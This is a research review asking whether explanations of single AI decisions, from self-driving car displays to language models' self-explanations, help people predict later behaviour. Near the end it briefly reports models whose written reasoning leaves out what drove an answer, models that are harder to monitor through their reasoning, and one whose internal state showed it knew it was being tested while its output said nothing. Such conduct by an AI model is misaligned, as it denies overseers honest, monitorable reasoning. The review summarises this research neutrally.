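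A remote operator can't look out of the window or feel the car brake. When she must decide whether a stopped car can drive around an obstacle, "vehicle ahead" is too vague, because a parked van and a bus letting off passengers call for different decisions. She also needs to know about errors that would only worry a passenger. Omeiza and colleagues argue that such information could help remote operators recognise when to take control, but they cite Kunze's fog study, in which the drivers sat in the car rather than operating it remotely.

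Research on ships comes closer to the remote operator's job. *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, a doctoral thesis, describes an experiment with 34 navigators who supervised a collision-avoidance system. Layers of information about the system's reasoning affected the navigators' situation awareness and performance, but not their mental workload. However, the review by Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group found that too much transparency could make operators perform worse.

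If a car's software mistakes a van for a bus, a passenger without controls can't do anything about it. The company can leave such errors off her screen and log them for developers, who can use them to improve the software. But hiding individual errors is defensible only if she can find out how reliable the service is before she decides to ride. For this reason, Omeiza and colleagues recommend publishing safety notes and reports on a car's components and modes.

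During the ride, she does need to know about a doubt that changes what the car does. The message "Slowing down because fog is limiting the sensors" reveals a weakness, but it also explains the change of speed. She learns that fog can limit the sensors, which may help her the next time she rides in it.

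## Do explanations of single decisions help people predict the next one?

Telling a passenger that her car slowed down because of fog may or may not help her predict where it will slow down next. To test this, researchers let people study some of a system's decisions, with or without explanations, and then ask them to predict others.

### How a prediction test works

The test has two versions, and both go back to a 2017 paper by Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim. In forward simulation, a person predicts the system's output for a new input. For example, she looks at a photograph of an unfamiliar overpass and says whether the car would brake there. In counterfactual simulation, she sees one input and the system's output, then predicts the output for a changed version of that input. For example, after seeing the car brake at an overpass in bright sun, she says whether it would brake there under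 cloud.

A prediction score is hard to interpret on its own. If a self-driving car brakes in 80% of the test cases, someone who always answers "brakes" scores 80%. People who score 84% after reading explanations may have learned a little from them or nothing at all. Researchers need a control group that sees the same decisions without explanations. If that group scores 83%, the explanations added only one point. Using equal numbers of cases with and without braking also helps, because always giving the same answer then scores only 50%.

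When a system is accurate, people can often predict its outputs without understanding how it works. If a classifier labels 90% of animal photographs correctly, a person who recognizes the animals can predict 90% of its labels. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, avoided this problem by balancing the cases the classifier got right against those it got wrong. They also tested people on different cases from the ones they explained, because explanations often reveal the answer. LIME, for example, shows the classifier's output alongside the reasons for it. Three earlier studies had tested people on the same cases they explained.

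Even new cases can be too easy a test if they closely resemble the old ones. According to *ALMANACS* (2023), a benchmark for explanations of language models, a predictor can get such cases right by interpolating between known ones, without understanding the system. The benchmark therefore uses test cases that differ systematically from those it explains. For the braking car, that could mean explaining decisions at overpasses and asking for predictions about tunnels.

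### What other measures miss

Questionnaires are the cheapest way to study mental models, but they record only how well people think they understand a system. *Micro-entries* (Block and Ragan, 2020) compares several alternatives. Interviews can bring out people's reasoning, but people forget details by the end of a session and overgeneralise. Thinking aloud captures ideas as they arise, but people tend to stop talking when a task becomes demanding. Diaries record how a mental model changes over time. They also make people reflect, which may improve the mental model the researcher is trying to measure.

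Prediction tests measure what a person can do with her mental model, but they don't show what it contains. She may predict correctly for the wrong reason, so Block and Ragan suggest also asking her how confident she is and why.

A wrong prediction is also hard to interpret, because different misunderstandings can produce the same score. *How to Answer Why* (Schrills and Franke, 2020) gives the example of an AI that diagnoses diabetes and takes the time of day into account, because meals affect blood sugar. One user may predict wrongly because she doesn't know that the time matters, and another because he misunderstands how it matters, so they need different explanations. Schrills and Franke propose asking people to reconstruct the system's rules from a list of conditions, so that researchers can count the missing and mistaken parts. Researchers need to know the real rules to mark the answers,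 so this works best with a system built for the experiment.

### Explanations that improved prediction

Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation on 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One classifier judged whether a sentence from a film review was positive. The other used personal records to judge whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The forward test had four steps:

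1. Participants studied 16 cases, with the classifier's answers but no explanations.
2. They predicted its answers for 16 or 32 new cases.
3. They studied the original 16 cases again, this time with explanations.
4. They predicted the answers for the new cases again.

In the counterfactual test, the explanation covered the original input, and participants predicted the classifier's answer for an edited version.

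LIME raised people's accuracy in predicting the income classifier's decisions by 11 percentage points, from an average of 71%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 20 points, so the true gain could be small or large. In the counterfactual tests, accuracy rose by about 10 points, from an average of 63%, when people saw explanations that compared each case with a prototype, or typical example. These prototypes are part of the classifier itself, which gives each case the label of the prototype it most resembles.

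The other three methods did not clearly help: a rule that nearly always leads to the same output, a series of edits that would flip the output, and a combination of all four kinds of explanation. On film reviews, no method clearly helped, and the changes ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 4. One plausible reason is that every personal record has the same few entries, so a lesson about one entry applies to the next record, whereas an important word in one review may never appear in another.

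Neither positive result is secure. The two main analyses made 20 comparisons, and on average one in 20 would look significant by chance. Practice may also have helped, since participants answered the same questions twice, but some methods produced almost no gain, which suggests the effect of practice was small. But the study could also easily have missed a real improvement of five points, because only a few people tested each method with each classifier.

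*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) had a larger sample and a separate control group. Its 64 participants predicted whether a neural network would recognise the cat or horse in each of 14 photographs. For each prediction, they could see 12 similar photographs and how the network had classified them. The network had recognised the animal in six of these, missed it in three, and reported an animal that wasn't there in the other three. Half the participants also saw heat maps of these examples.

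People who saw heat maps predicted 60.7% of the outcomes correctly, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't. That is less than one extra correct answer for every 14 questions, and the difference was only just statistically significant. Participants had good reason to try, since they earned an extra 50 pence for each correct answer. The conditions also favoured the heat maps, because the researchers had picked examples that the network represented as similar to the test photograph.

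The heat maps did teach people which parts of an image the network responded to. In one of the researchers' examples, the map of a correctly recognised train highlighted the rails. In another photograph, the network wrongly reported a train, and the map highlighted lines that looked like rails. Someone who compares the two can guess that the network will report a train whenever an image contains something like rails. Several explanations together can suggest a general rule, but the participants' low scores show that the right one is hard to find. Alqaraawi and colleagues conclude that researchers should look beyond explanations of single cases.

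A much larger set of experiments, with 1,250 people, showed more clearly that information about a model can help people predict it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, compares models with few or many features, and with visible or hidden workings. According to Alqaraawi and colleagues, participants estimated a model's output better when it used two features rather than eight and they could see the weight of each.

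These were linear models, which multiply each feature by a fixed weight and add up the results. Anyone who knows the two weights can work out the next output with a calculator. Alqaraawi and colleagues object that such models don't reflect the complexity of current systems. The weights also explain the whole system, because they apply to every case. The experiments therefore support showing people how a simple system works, but they don't show that explaining one decision helps people predict the next.

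Some other research also found benefits. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) cites an online study of 120 people that tested explanations of individual decisions by an agent playing the strategy game StarCraft II. Part of the test was to choose the agent's next action from a list. The explanations did significantly better than the alternatives tested. An experiment by Lim and others found that rules helped people understand how a system behaves, especially rules that explained why it did something rather than why it didn't do something else.

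### People who learned something but predicted no better

Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, asked 45 people without diabetes to imagine they had it. A fictitious system advised them to take a higher or lower dose of insulin than usual. Participants first studied its advice in 18 situations, each described by three factors such as planned exercise, hours of sleep and temperature. They then predicted its advice in 30 new situations and named the factor they thought had decided it.

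The researchers split the participants into three groups:

- One group saw a rule with each piece of advice, stating the threshold at which the advice would change. For temperature, the threshold was 26°C.
- Another saw two similar past situations, one in which the same advice had been right and one in which different advice had been.
- The control group saw no explanations.

People who saw rules were significantly better at naming the decisive factor, but neither kind of explanation significantly improved people's predictions of the advice. Afterward, most people who had seen explanations said they found them hard to apply to new situations, and several wanted to know why a rule held.

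In a second experiment, with another 45 people, explanations didn't significantly improve participants' own choice of dose either. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest this is because both kinds of explanation "only provide details relevant for a single decision", and not the underlying reasons.

Their suggestion is plausible, but the experiments didn't test it, because no group saw an explanation of the whole system. The rules also applied to more than one decision. The thresholds stayed the same throughout the first experiment, and only six of the nine factors affected the advice, so a participant who remembered six rules had enough information to predict it. People may have failed to remember the rules or to apply them.

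Participants may also have had little left to learn from the explanations. People who saw none named the decisive factor correctly nearly 70% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing, and the researchers suspect that the advice was too intuitive. For example, someone who knows that exercise lowers blood sugar can predict the advice without studying the system. With about 15 people in each group, the experiment could detect only large differences.

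In *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2020) used a real system that answered questions about cooking videos, such as whether someone had cut an orange on a plate. They recruited 160 people online. One group saw explanations that marked the relevant parts of the video and showed how likely each action, object and location was to appear there. A second group saw explanations for different questions, and a third saw no explanations. A fourth group answered the questions without the system's help.

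Over 20 questions, people who saw accurate explanations found the right answers faster and made fewer mistakes than people who saw only the system's answers. The researchers then asked everyone who had used the system to predict its answers to new questions. Prediction accuracy didn't differ significantly among the three groups, including the group that had seen explanations that belonged to other questions.

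This suggests that an explanation can help someone judge the answer in front of her without teaching her how the system behaves. If the system marks the moment when the person supposedly cut the orange, she can watch that moment and check the answer. But the mark doesn't help her with the next question, which concerns a different moment.

The prediction test may also not have been sensitive enough to detect what people had learned. The system was right 80% of the time in the first part, so a participant could watch each new video, answer the question herself and assume the system would agree, whether or not she had learned anything about its mistakes.

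Anderson and colleagues tested prediction in a game where people couldn't predict the system's choice just by solving the task themselves. An AI agent controls a tank and repeatedly chooses which of several objects to attack. It had learned by trial and error to earn as many points as possible. The researchers divided 124 students who had never taken an AI course into four groups. One group saw heat maps of the objects that most affected the agent's estimates of how many points each attack would earn. Another saw bars that broke down those estimates by source, such as damaging an enemy fort. A third group saw both, and the fourth saw neither.

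Each student predicted 14 of the agent's decisions, and saw the explanation of each one only after predicting it. At the end, the students described how the agent worked. Anderson and colleagues expected explanations of individual decisions to add up to an understanding of the agent's overall strategy.

The explanations helped to some extent. Students who saw both kinds described the agent significantly better than those who saw neither. Eight students, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed that the agent gave far too much weight to the points it might lose by hitting its own side.

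Predictions were much less consistent. In three of the 14 decisions, students with both explanations had the lowest accuracy of any group, and students with none had the highest. In one of these cases, a student without explanations correctly guessed that the agent would attack the enemy with the least health, while a student with both explanations tried to account for the agent's own health and other factors, and guessed wrong. In four other decisions, no group did better than random guessing.

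The bars did help people a little with the agent's counterintuitive habit of ignoring enemy tanks unless there was nothing else to attack, even when a tank was threatening a friendly city. In all three situations with an enemy tank, the two groups that had seen the bars predicted best, but in two of those situations even they did no better than random guessing. The bars could reveal this habit because they showed what the agent expected to gain from every option, including the ones it rejected.

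No group showed evidence of getting better at predicting over the 14 decisions. Improvement would have been hard to see because the decisions differed so much in difficulty, but the result still counts against the idea that explanations of single decisions quickly build up to an accurate mental model.

### Explanations from a real self-driving car

Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, report the most encouraging results. They tested explanations in a real car on closed courses, with an experienced safety driver. They had also changed the car's planning software so that its decisions depended on the reasons it displayed. It works like this:

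1. The software generates 146 possible paths for the car.
2. For each path, a classifier estimates how well the situation matches types that people recognise, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist".
3. Another component scores each path using only those estimates.
4. The car takes the path with the highest score, and a screen shows the estimates for that path as percentages.

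This design addresses a weakness of the driving models whose written reasons barely affected their paths. The component that scores the paths receives only the estimates, so the estimates help cause the decision. In simulation, the modified software drove about as well as the original.

The estimates can still be wrong about the road. When the classifier reported a type of situation, it was right only 23% of the time on average. But if the software brakes because it wrongly detects a stopped vehicle, "approaching stopped vehicle" faithfully explains why it brakes.

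Three events on the test courses changed the driver's beliefs about the car:

| What the car did | What the driver first believed | What the screen showed | What the team then found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped before a passenger pick-up area | It was stopping for the area | "Close to another vehicle" | It drove on once the driver had moved it away from the parked cars |
| Stopped beside a traffic cone | It was stopping for the cone | "Approaching stopped vehicle", though there was none | It stopped in the same place after they removed the cone |
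| Stopped for a cyclist | It could handle cyclists | A probability below 1% for "close to cyclist" | The planning software had ignored the cyclist, and a backup system had stopped the car |

The traffic cone is very similar to the shadow under the overpass. The driver had formed a reasonable but false belief, and the explanation pointed to a better one that the team could test. Someone who still blamed the cone would have expected the car to drive on once the cone was gone.

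But removing the cone would have corrected the driver's belief even without a screen. The explanation added a reason to try it, but an ordinary passenger can't move objects on the road to test an explanation. The explanation also left out why the software detected a vehicle that wasn't there, so the driver couldn't tell where else it would make the same mistake.

The cyclist example shows that understanding one component better doesn't always lead to better predictions of what the whole car will do. The driver expected the car to stop for cyclists, and it did so every time. After seeing the low percentages, the driver became more cautious and switched on self-driving at lower speeds. Kenny and colleagues consider this caution justified, and it probably was, since it's risky to rely on a backup. But a driver who based predictions on the screen would have wrongly expected the car not to stop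 for the next cyclist.

In the pick-up area, the researchers used a different version of the software, in which the classifier ran alongside the planner without affecting it. They acknowledge that this version may be less faithful.

To test whether the explanations would convince other people, they showed videos of the three events to 120 people online. Half saw the car's explanation, and the others read only that the car had learned to drive from human experts. Everyone then rated how much they agreed with the driver's first, mistaken belief. Average agreement was 3.37 out of 7 with the car's explanation and 5.46 without it, a very large difference.

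This shows that the explanations led people to doubt a false belief about something that had already happened. It doesn't show how much better they could predict what the car would do next, because nobody asked them to. The paper's abstract says that the explanations let the driver predict the car's behaviour better, but the evidence for this is the sequence of events on the test courses. It includes no prediction score and no driver without explanations for comparison.

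The online study originally included a fourth event, in which the car braked and the screen again showed "approaching stopped vehicle". The researchers left this event out of their results after discovering that the explanation was wrong: the car had braked because the component that generates paths had failed. Yet for this event too, people who had seen the explanation disagreed significantly more with the driver's belief. The ratings are therefore evidence that people found an explanation convincing, but not that it was correct.

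The percentage for "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before the car stopped at the cone, so a driver could also use the screen in a simpler way, by expecting the car to brake when that percentage rose. This is useful, but as with the supply robot's display, she might predict no better than before once the screen was off.

### Feeling able to predict

In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) asked how well people's confidence in their predictions matches their accuracy. They used a simple program that judges whether a restaurant review is positive by adding up a score for each word. It makes systematic mistakes, such as classifying "Wasn't good..." as positive. Two hundred people studied 20 of its decisions, half of which were wrong. They then predicted its answers for new sentences and rated how predictable they found the program.

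Some participants saw the importance of each word as a heat map or a bar chart, and others saw no explanation. Some could also type in their own sentences and see what the program did with them. People rated the program as more predictable when they saw heat maps than when they saw bar charts, although both contained the same information. But neither the type of explanation nor the chance to try their own sentences had a significant effect on how many answers they predicted correctly, though about a fifth of those who could try their own sentences never did.

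These explanations were faithful by design, because the program used the word scores to decide. Unfaithfulness therefore can't explain why people predicted no better. However, the displays showed only how much each word mattered, not whether it pushed the answer towards positive or negative. Explanations that included the direction might have helped more.

Random noise in the word scores made people's predictions significantly worse, but they felt just as able to predict the program. Schuff and colleagues suspect that people relied on their own judgement of the sentences and mistook this for knowledge of the program.

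Other researchers also found that ratings are a poor substitute for testing people's predictions. In the insulin experiment, people who saw rules felt that they understood the system better, but the correlation between how well people felt they understood it and how well they predicted its decisions was almost exactly zero. Hase and Bansal found that people's ratings of explanations didn't predict how much the explanations helped them. People gave the combination of all four methods some of the highest ratings, although it didn't clearly improve their predictions.

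There may still be some link. In a more flexible analysis that accounted for trust and other factors, Schuff and colleagues found that people who considered the program more predictable were moderately better at predicting it, while people who trusted it more were worse at predicting it.

### What helped, and by how much

Where explanations of single decisions clearly improved prediction, the gains were about 6 to 11 percentage points. An 11-point gain is worthwhile because it would remove more than a third of people's mistakes on the income classifier. Most of the groups were small, so the results without a significant change don't prove that explanations had no effect, but they make it unlikely that such explanations reliably produce large improvements within a session of an hour or two.

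| What people saw | What they had to predict | Effect on prediction | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME's attributions | A classifier's judgement of someone's income | 11 points better, from an average of 71% | Hase and Bansal |
| Comparison with a typical example | A classifier's output after an edit to the input | About 10 points better, from an average of 63% | Hase and Bansal |
| Any of five kinds of explanation | A classifier's judgement of a film review | No significant change | Hase and Bansal |
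| Heat maps of similar photographs | Whether a neural network would recognise an animal | About 6 points better, 61% instead of 55% | Alqaraawi and colleagues |
| The weights of a simple linear model, a whole-system explanation | The model's output | Better, especially with two features instead of eight | *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* |
| Rules or similar past situations | Advice on insulin doses | No significant change | van der Waa and colleagues |
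| Marked video segments and scores | Answers to questions about cooking videos | No significant change | Nourani and colleagues |
| Heat maps and bars of expected points | A game-playing agent's next target | Better for some decisions, worse for others | Anderson and colleagues |
| Heat maps or bar charts of word importance | A program's judgement of a restaurant review | No significant change | Schuff and colleagues |
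| The types of situation a self-driving car detected | Nothing; they rated a mistaken belief about the car | Not measured; agreement with the belief was 3.4 out of 7 instead of 5.5 | Kenny and colleagues |

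## Do language models' explanations of their own answers make them more predictable?

Separate software usually computes heat maps, attributions and rules, but a language model can write a self-explanation, its own verbal account of why it gave an answer. For example, a chatbot asked whether eagles can fly might answer "yes" and add that all birds can fly. Self-explanations seem ideal for improving a user's mental model because they are in plain words and often state a general rule. A user who reads that all birds can fly will expect the chatbot to say that penguins can fly too.

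### Reasoning before the answer and justification after it

A model can write out its reasoning before it answers, which researchers call a chain of thought, or justify its answer afterwards, which they call a post-hoc explanation.

Language models write one small piece of text at a time, and each piece depends on everything before it. A chain of thought can therefore influence the answer that follows, but a justification written after the answer cannot. The answer also depends on the question, so a model can reach it without relying on the chain of thought. For example, some driving models that state reasons planned almost the same path when researchers changed the meaning of those reasons.

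In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that language models' reasoning can leave out what influenced an answer. They gave models multiple-choice examples arranged so that the correct option was always (A). The models became more likely to choose (A) on the next question, but their reasoning gave other reasons for the choice. Newer models rarely fall for such tricks, so this kind of test is now less informative.

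*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives further reasons to doubt that explanations make models more predictable. A model may invent a rationale or offer one that pleases the user, and the same question can produce a different answer and explanation on another run. Asking for an explanation can also make a model's answers less accurate, so the behaviour a user sees when she asks for reasons may differ slightly from the behaviour she wants to understand.

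An unfaithful explanation can still help a user predict a chatbot's answers. Suppose the chatbot says that eagles fly because all birds fly, but it has memorised the fact about eagles and never applies the rule. If it also says that gulls, sparrows and penguins fly, the rule predicts its answers even though it didn't produce them. A complete list of the model's internal numbers would be a perfectly faithful explanation, but nobody could use it to predict an answer. Sun (2026) therefore treats faithfulness, plausibility to readers and usefulness as separate qualities that need separate tests in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*.

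### The first prediction tests

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, were the first to apply the counterfactual version of the prediction test to explanations in free text. They used yes-or-no questions that require some background knowledge:

1. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 answered a question and explained its answer, with the explanation either before or after the answer.
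2. Language models wrote ten related questions that the explanation might settle.
3. People judged whether the explanation implied an answer to each one, and if so, which. They used common sense for anything it left out.
4. The researchers put the related questions to the model and counted how often it gave the answer people expected.

An explanation can be sensible and factually correct and still give the reader a false expectation. For example, GPT-4 said that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because most people in Morocco are Muslim and don't eat pork. A reader would then expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said the opposite.

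When people used a model's explanation to predict its answers, they were right about 80% of the time. This is a poor result because the researchers counted only questions where the explanation clearly implied an answer. Chains of thought did no better than justifications written after the answer.

How plausible people found an explanation was almost unrelated to how well it predicted the model's answers (the correlation was about 0.01). Chen and colleagues conclude that training models to write explanations people like may not make the models more predictable.

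The study had no group that predicted without explanations, so the 80% doesn't show how much the explanations helped. People also disagreed about what an explanation implied. For example, one explanation compared the lifespans of monkeys and humans. Some people thought it also implied an answer to whether turtles outlive sharks, because it showed how the model would compare them. Others thought it didn't, because it didn't give the lifespan of turtles or sharks.

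### People became much more confident but hardly more accurate

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, added the missing comparison between predictions made with and without explanations. They asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to altered versions of 50 yes-or-no questions. Participants first saw the original question, GPT-4's answer and the altered question. In a second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation. With each prediction, they rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and wrote down how they had decided.

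Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38, but accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. With about 700 predictions in each phase, the gain in accuracy could easily be due to chance. The rise in confidence is much larger, although some of it may come from considering the same question twice.

The results depended on how the researchers had altered the question:

| Change to the question | Example | Correct without explanation | Correct with it |
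|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a fact | "Is this animal a good pet?" now mentions that it is a wild tiger | 76% | 82% |
| Swaps a word | "Car" becomes "sports car" | 76% | 80% |
| Changes a quantity | "All birds" becomes "some birds" | 82% | 84% |
| Reverses an assumption | France has a president instead of a king | 36% | 40% |
| A language model writes a related question | Varies | 53% | 53% |

When the new question reversed an assumption, people predicted GPT-4's answer less accurately than chance, even with the explanation. Many participants seem to have started by assuming that GPT-4 would repeat its first answer, which works well unless the new question changes something important.

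Participants' notes show that explanations most clearly helped when they stated a criterion that GPT-4 applied again. In one case, the explanation mentioned a programme that gives free or cheap school lunches to eligible students. A participant concluded that only some students could count on lunch, and used this to predict the answer to a question about "few students".

Other explanations only confirmed what people had already guessed, or didn't cover the condition that the new question changed. In one, GPT-4 wrote that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737 "if all conditions align". When the conditions changed, the participant wrote that she couldn't tell whether GPT-4 would still say yes.

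A persuasive detail could also turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. An explanation about mail carriers compared their work with more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth use the case to show that a detail can sound relevant without determining the next answer.

The two-point gain may not apply to current models, since GPT-4 came out in 2023 and is several generations old. The study is also small, and its participants saw one explanation at a time, without the follow-up questions a chatbot user can ask. But it measured people's predictions, while most of the more favourable studies of self-explanations used language models in place of human participants.

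### Better results when language models make the predictions

Hong and Roth also asked two language models to make the predictions. With explanations, the weaker of the two improved by about 31 percentage points on average and the stronger by about 15. Some of this may reflect a greater willingness to guess, because the models could decline to predict, but both gains are much larger than the two points for people.

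A second study, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), compared self-explanations with attributions turned into sentences, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". Three small language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5 mini tried to predict each model's exact answers to other questions about the same passages, with and without an explanation of the first answer.

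| Explanation | Gain in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 18 to 24 |
| Most influential sentence in the passage | 10 to 17 |
| Justification written after the answer | 3 to 4 |
| The same attributions, rewritten more fluently by a language model | About 2 |
| Most influential single word or word part | −1 to +1 |

The ranking suggests that a whole sentence is more useful than one highlighted word, because people and models need enough context to interpret an attribution. It also suggests that a fluent rewrite can make an explanation more pleasant to read but lose the useful information.

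Chain of thought did far better than justification here, unlike in the two earlier studies. One reason may be that the reasoning contained facts from the passage that also helped with the next question. To test how much of the gain was specific to the model, the researchers gave GPT-5 mini one model's reasoning and asked it to predict another model's answers. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24 points and of the other two models' answers by 18. About three quarters of the benefit therefore seems to come from information about the task that would help predict any competent model.

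In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models made yes-or-no judgements about short descriptions, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was likely to resign. Five other language models then predicted each model's judgement of a similar case that differed in one or two details, first without the model's explanation of its original judgement and then with it.

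Self-explanations helped for all 18 models, by 4 to 11 percentage points. Because a predictor that is already right most of the time has little room to improve, the researchers also calculated the share of the possible improvement that the explanations achieved:

$$\text{NSG}=\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}$$

Here $A$ is the accuracy of the predictions, and NSG stands for normalised simulatability gain. If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, they remove 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, so the NSG is 30%. NSG ranged from 11% to 37% across the 18 models.

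This is good evidence that self-explanations contain useful information. But explanations misled all five predictors at once in 6% to 15% of cases. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Anyone who relied on the stated principle would have predicted the opposite. GPT-5.2 chose the option that killed the men in both versions, but did not mention this in its explanation.

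Mayne and colleagues treat better prediction as a sign of faithfulness, so they had to rule out the possibility that any sensible explanation would help just as much. They replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, such as Claude instead of GPT-5. The replacements helped almost as much. For the GPT-5 models, the average NSG was 36% with their own explanations and 32% with the replacements, and the other families showed smaller differences.

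Self-explanations had a small but consistent advantage, so they seem to contain some information about the model that an outside observer can't work out from the answer. But about nine tenths of their benefit came from reasons that another capable model would also have given, such as the medical grounds for suspecting heart disease.

The kind of task mattered more. NSG was 43% for diabetes and 6% for moral dilemmas. Patient records all have the same few entries, as do the income records for which LIME had helped people. Most questions people ask chatbots are less uniform.

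### Language models are poor stand-ins for people

Using language models as judges costs little enough that studies can cover thousands of cases, but the results show how useful explanations are to people only if the judges use explanations as people do. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues found in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) that such judges can score well while making little use of the explanations.

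Researchers asked language models to predict the output of classifiers that sorted texts, for example news by topic or short biographies by profession. In one condition, the predicting model saw only the text and the names of the categories, without explanations or examples of the classifier's decisions. It still predicted more than 70% of the outputs correctly on several datasets. The researchers had chosen the texts so that the classifier misclassified about half of them, so a model that always gave the correct category would have matched the classifier only about 50% of the time. To reach 70%, the predicting model must have reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, probably because the same texts were difficult for both.

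When the researchers added explanations, predictions changed little for three of the four judges. They then replaced the category names with labels such as "Class 1", so that the judge couldn't predict answers simply by solving the task itself. But an explanation could reveal what the labels meant, which created another shortcut. A deliberately empty explanation, which only linked "Class 1" with "surgeon", beat all the real explanations of its type.

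Poché and colleagues used fairly small judges, and they don't claim that the judges ignored explanations altogether. The shortcut doesn't by itself undermine Mayne's results, because if a judge can predict well without an explanation, the measured gain from explanations should be too small. But the shortcut does show that a judge's score depends heavily on what the judge already knows about the task, and a person may know much more or much less.

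The best evidence that language-model judges and people predict differently comes from the 28-person study, in which the judge agreed with people's yes-or-no predictions only about 60% of the time. In the 2023 study, GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, but it only had to judge what an explanation implied, which is easier than predicting another system's answer. Such predictions also involve habits and prior beliefs about that system. An explanation that improves a judge's predictions by 15 points may therefore not do the same for a person's.

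### What people infer from a few answers

Chatbot users often form an impression of what the chatbot can do from some good or bad answers, and don't read its explanations as descriptions of the chatbot.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected nearly 19,000 examples, across 79 tasks, of how learning that a question had received a right or wrong answer changed people's expectations about other questions. These changes followed regular patterns, so software could predict them fairly well, but language models' performance often didn't fit the patterns. For example, a language model may solve a hard physics problem but fail at simple arithmetic, which would be very unlikely for a person.

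When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse than less capable ones on the questions people chose to give them. People who see a model answer many hard questions correctly are more likely to trust it with others that it will get wrong. An explanation of one impressive answer could make this worse if users take it as further evidence that the model is generally competent.

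*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar finding for explanations of single answers. People who read a model's normal explanations overestimated how often it was right. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

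This experiment measured whether people could judge the answer they were reading, so it doesn't show that they could predict the next one. But it suggests that chatbots could easily be improved by having them write "I'm not sure" when an answer is likely to be wrong. Users would then learn something about the chatbot's reliability that they wouldn't learn from a longer argument for the answer.

### Reasoning that models no longer write down

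Models have recently become better at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and to some changes in architecture. Later stages of training can also make a model better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI calls its measures imperfect but expects more capable models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

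Anthropic has found the same trend. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. These findings matter to users as well as to researchers who monitor models for dangerous behaviour. If an answer depends on steps that the model never writes down, a user can't learn about those steps by reading its reasoning.

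Users may not see the model's full reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), as of May OpenAI gave its customers summaries instead of the full text, and some of Anthropic's models showed no reasoning unless the customer changed a setting. A summary is easier to read, but it can omit a criterion that would have helped the user predict the model's next answer.

Developers might be able to reverse part of the trend. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a training method that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its own output. The method made reasoning more useful for monitoring in three models whose reasoning had become less useful for it. But the reward concerns the answer that follows the reasoning, so the training may not help a user predict the model's answers to other questions.

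Another approach is to translate the model's internal activity directly into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) does this with two copies of the model. One turns internal numbers into a description, and the other tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the internal state. During tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model had registered that it was being tested in cases where its written output didn't mention this.

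The training doesn't directly reward translations for being true or readable, so the researchers checked important findings with other methods. Lindsey writes that methods for inspecting a model's internal activity have become more urgent because models may put less of their thinking into words. Translations could give users information that a self-explanation leaves out. But each translation describes the model's internal state at one moment, so a user would still have to work out what it implies for the next question.

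## Why might an explanation of one decision not carry over to others?

Users have to work out what an explanation of one decision implies for the next, and their conclusions depend partly on what they already believe. *Considerations on explainable AI and users' mental models* (Rutjes, Willemsen and IJsselsteijn, 2019) draws on theories from the social sciences and human-computer interaction to argue that an explanation succeeds when the user understands the AI system well. It says the key is to capture the user's mental model and take it into account while explaining. This advice doesn't imply that explanations of single decisions must fail.

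An explanation of one decision may not carry over to others when users interpret it using different beliefs about the system. Suppose two passengers read "Braked for object in lane" after their car brakes at a sunny overpass. One has heard that cameras can mistake shadows for obstacles, so she expects the car to brake at the next sunny overpass too. The other believes the cameras see better than he does, so he concludes that he missed something on the road and expects a smooth ride next time.

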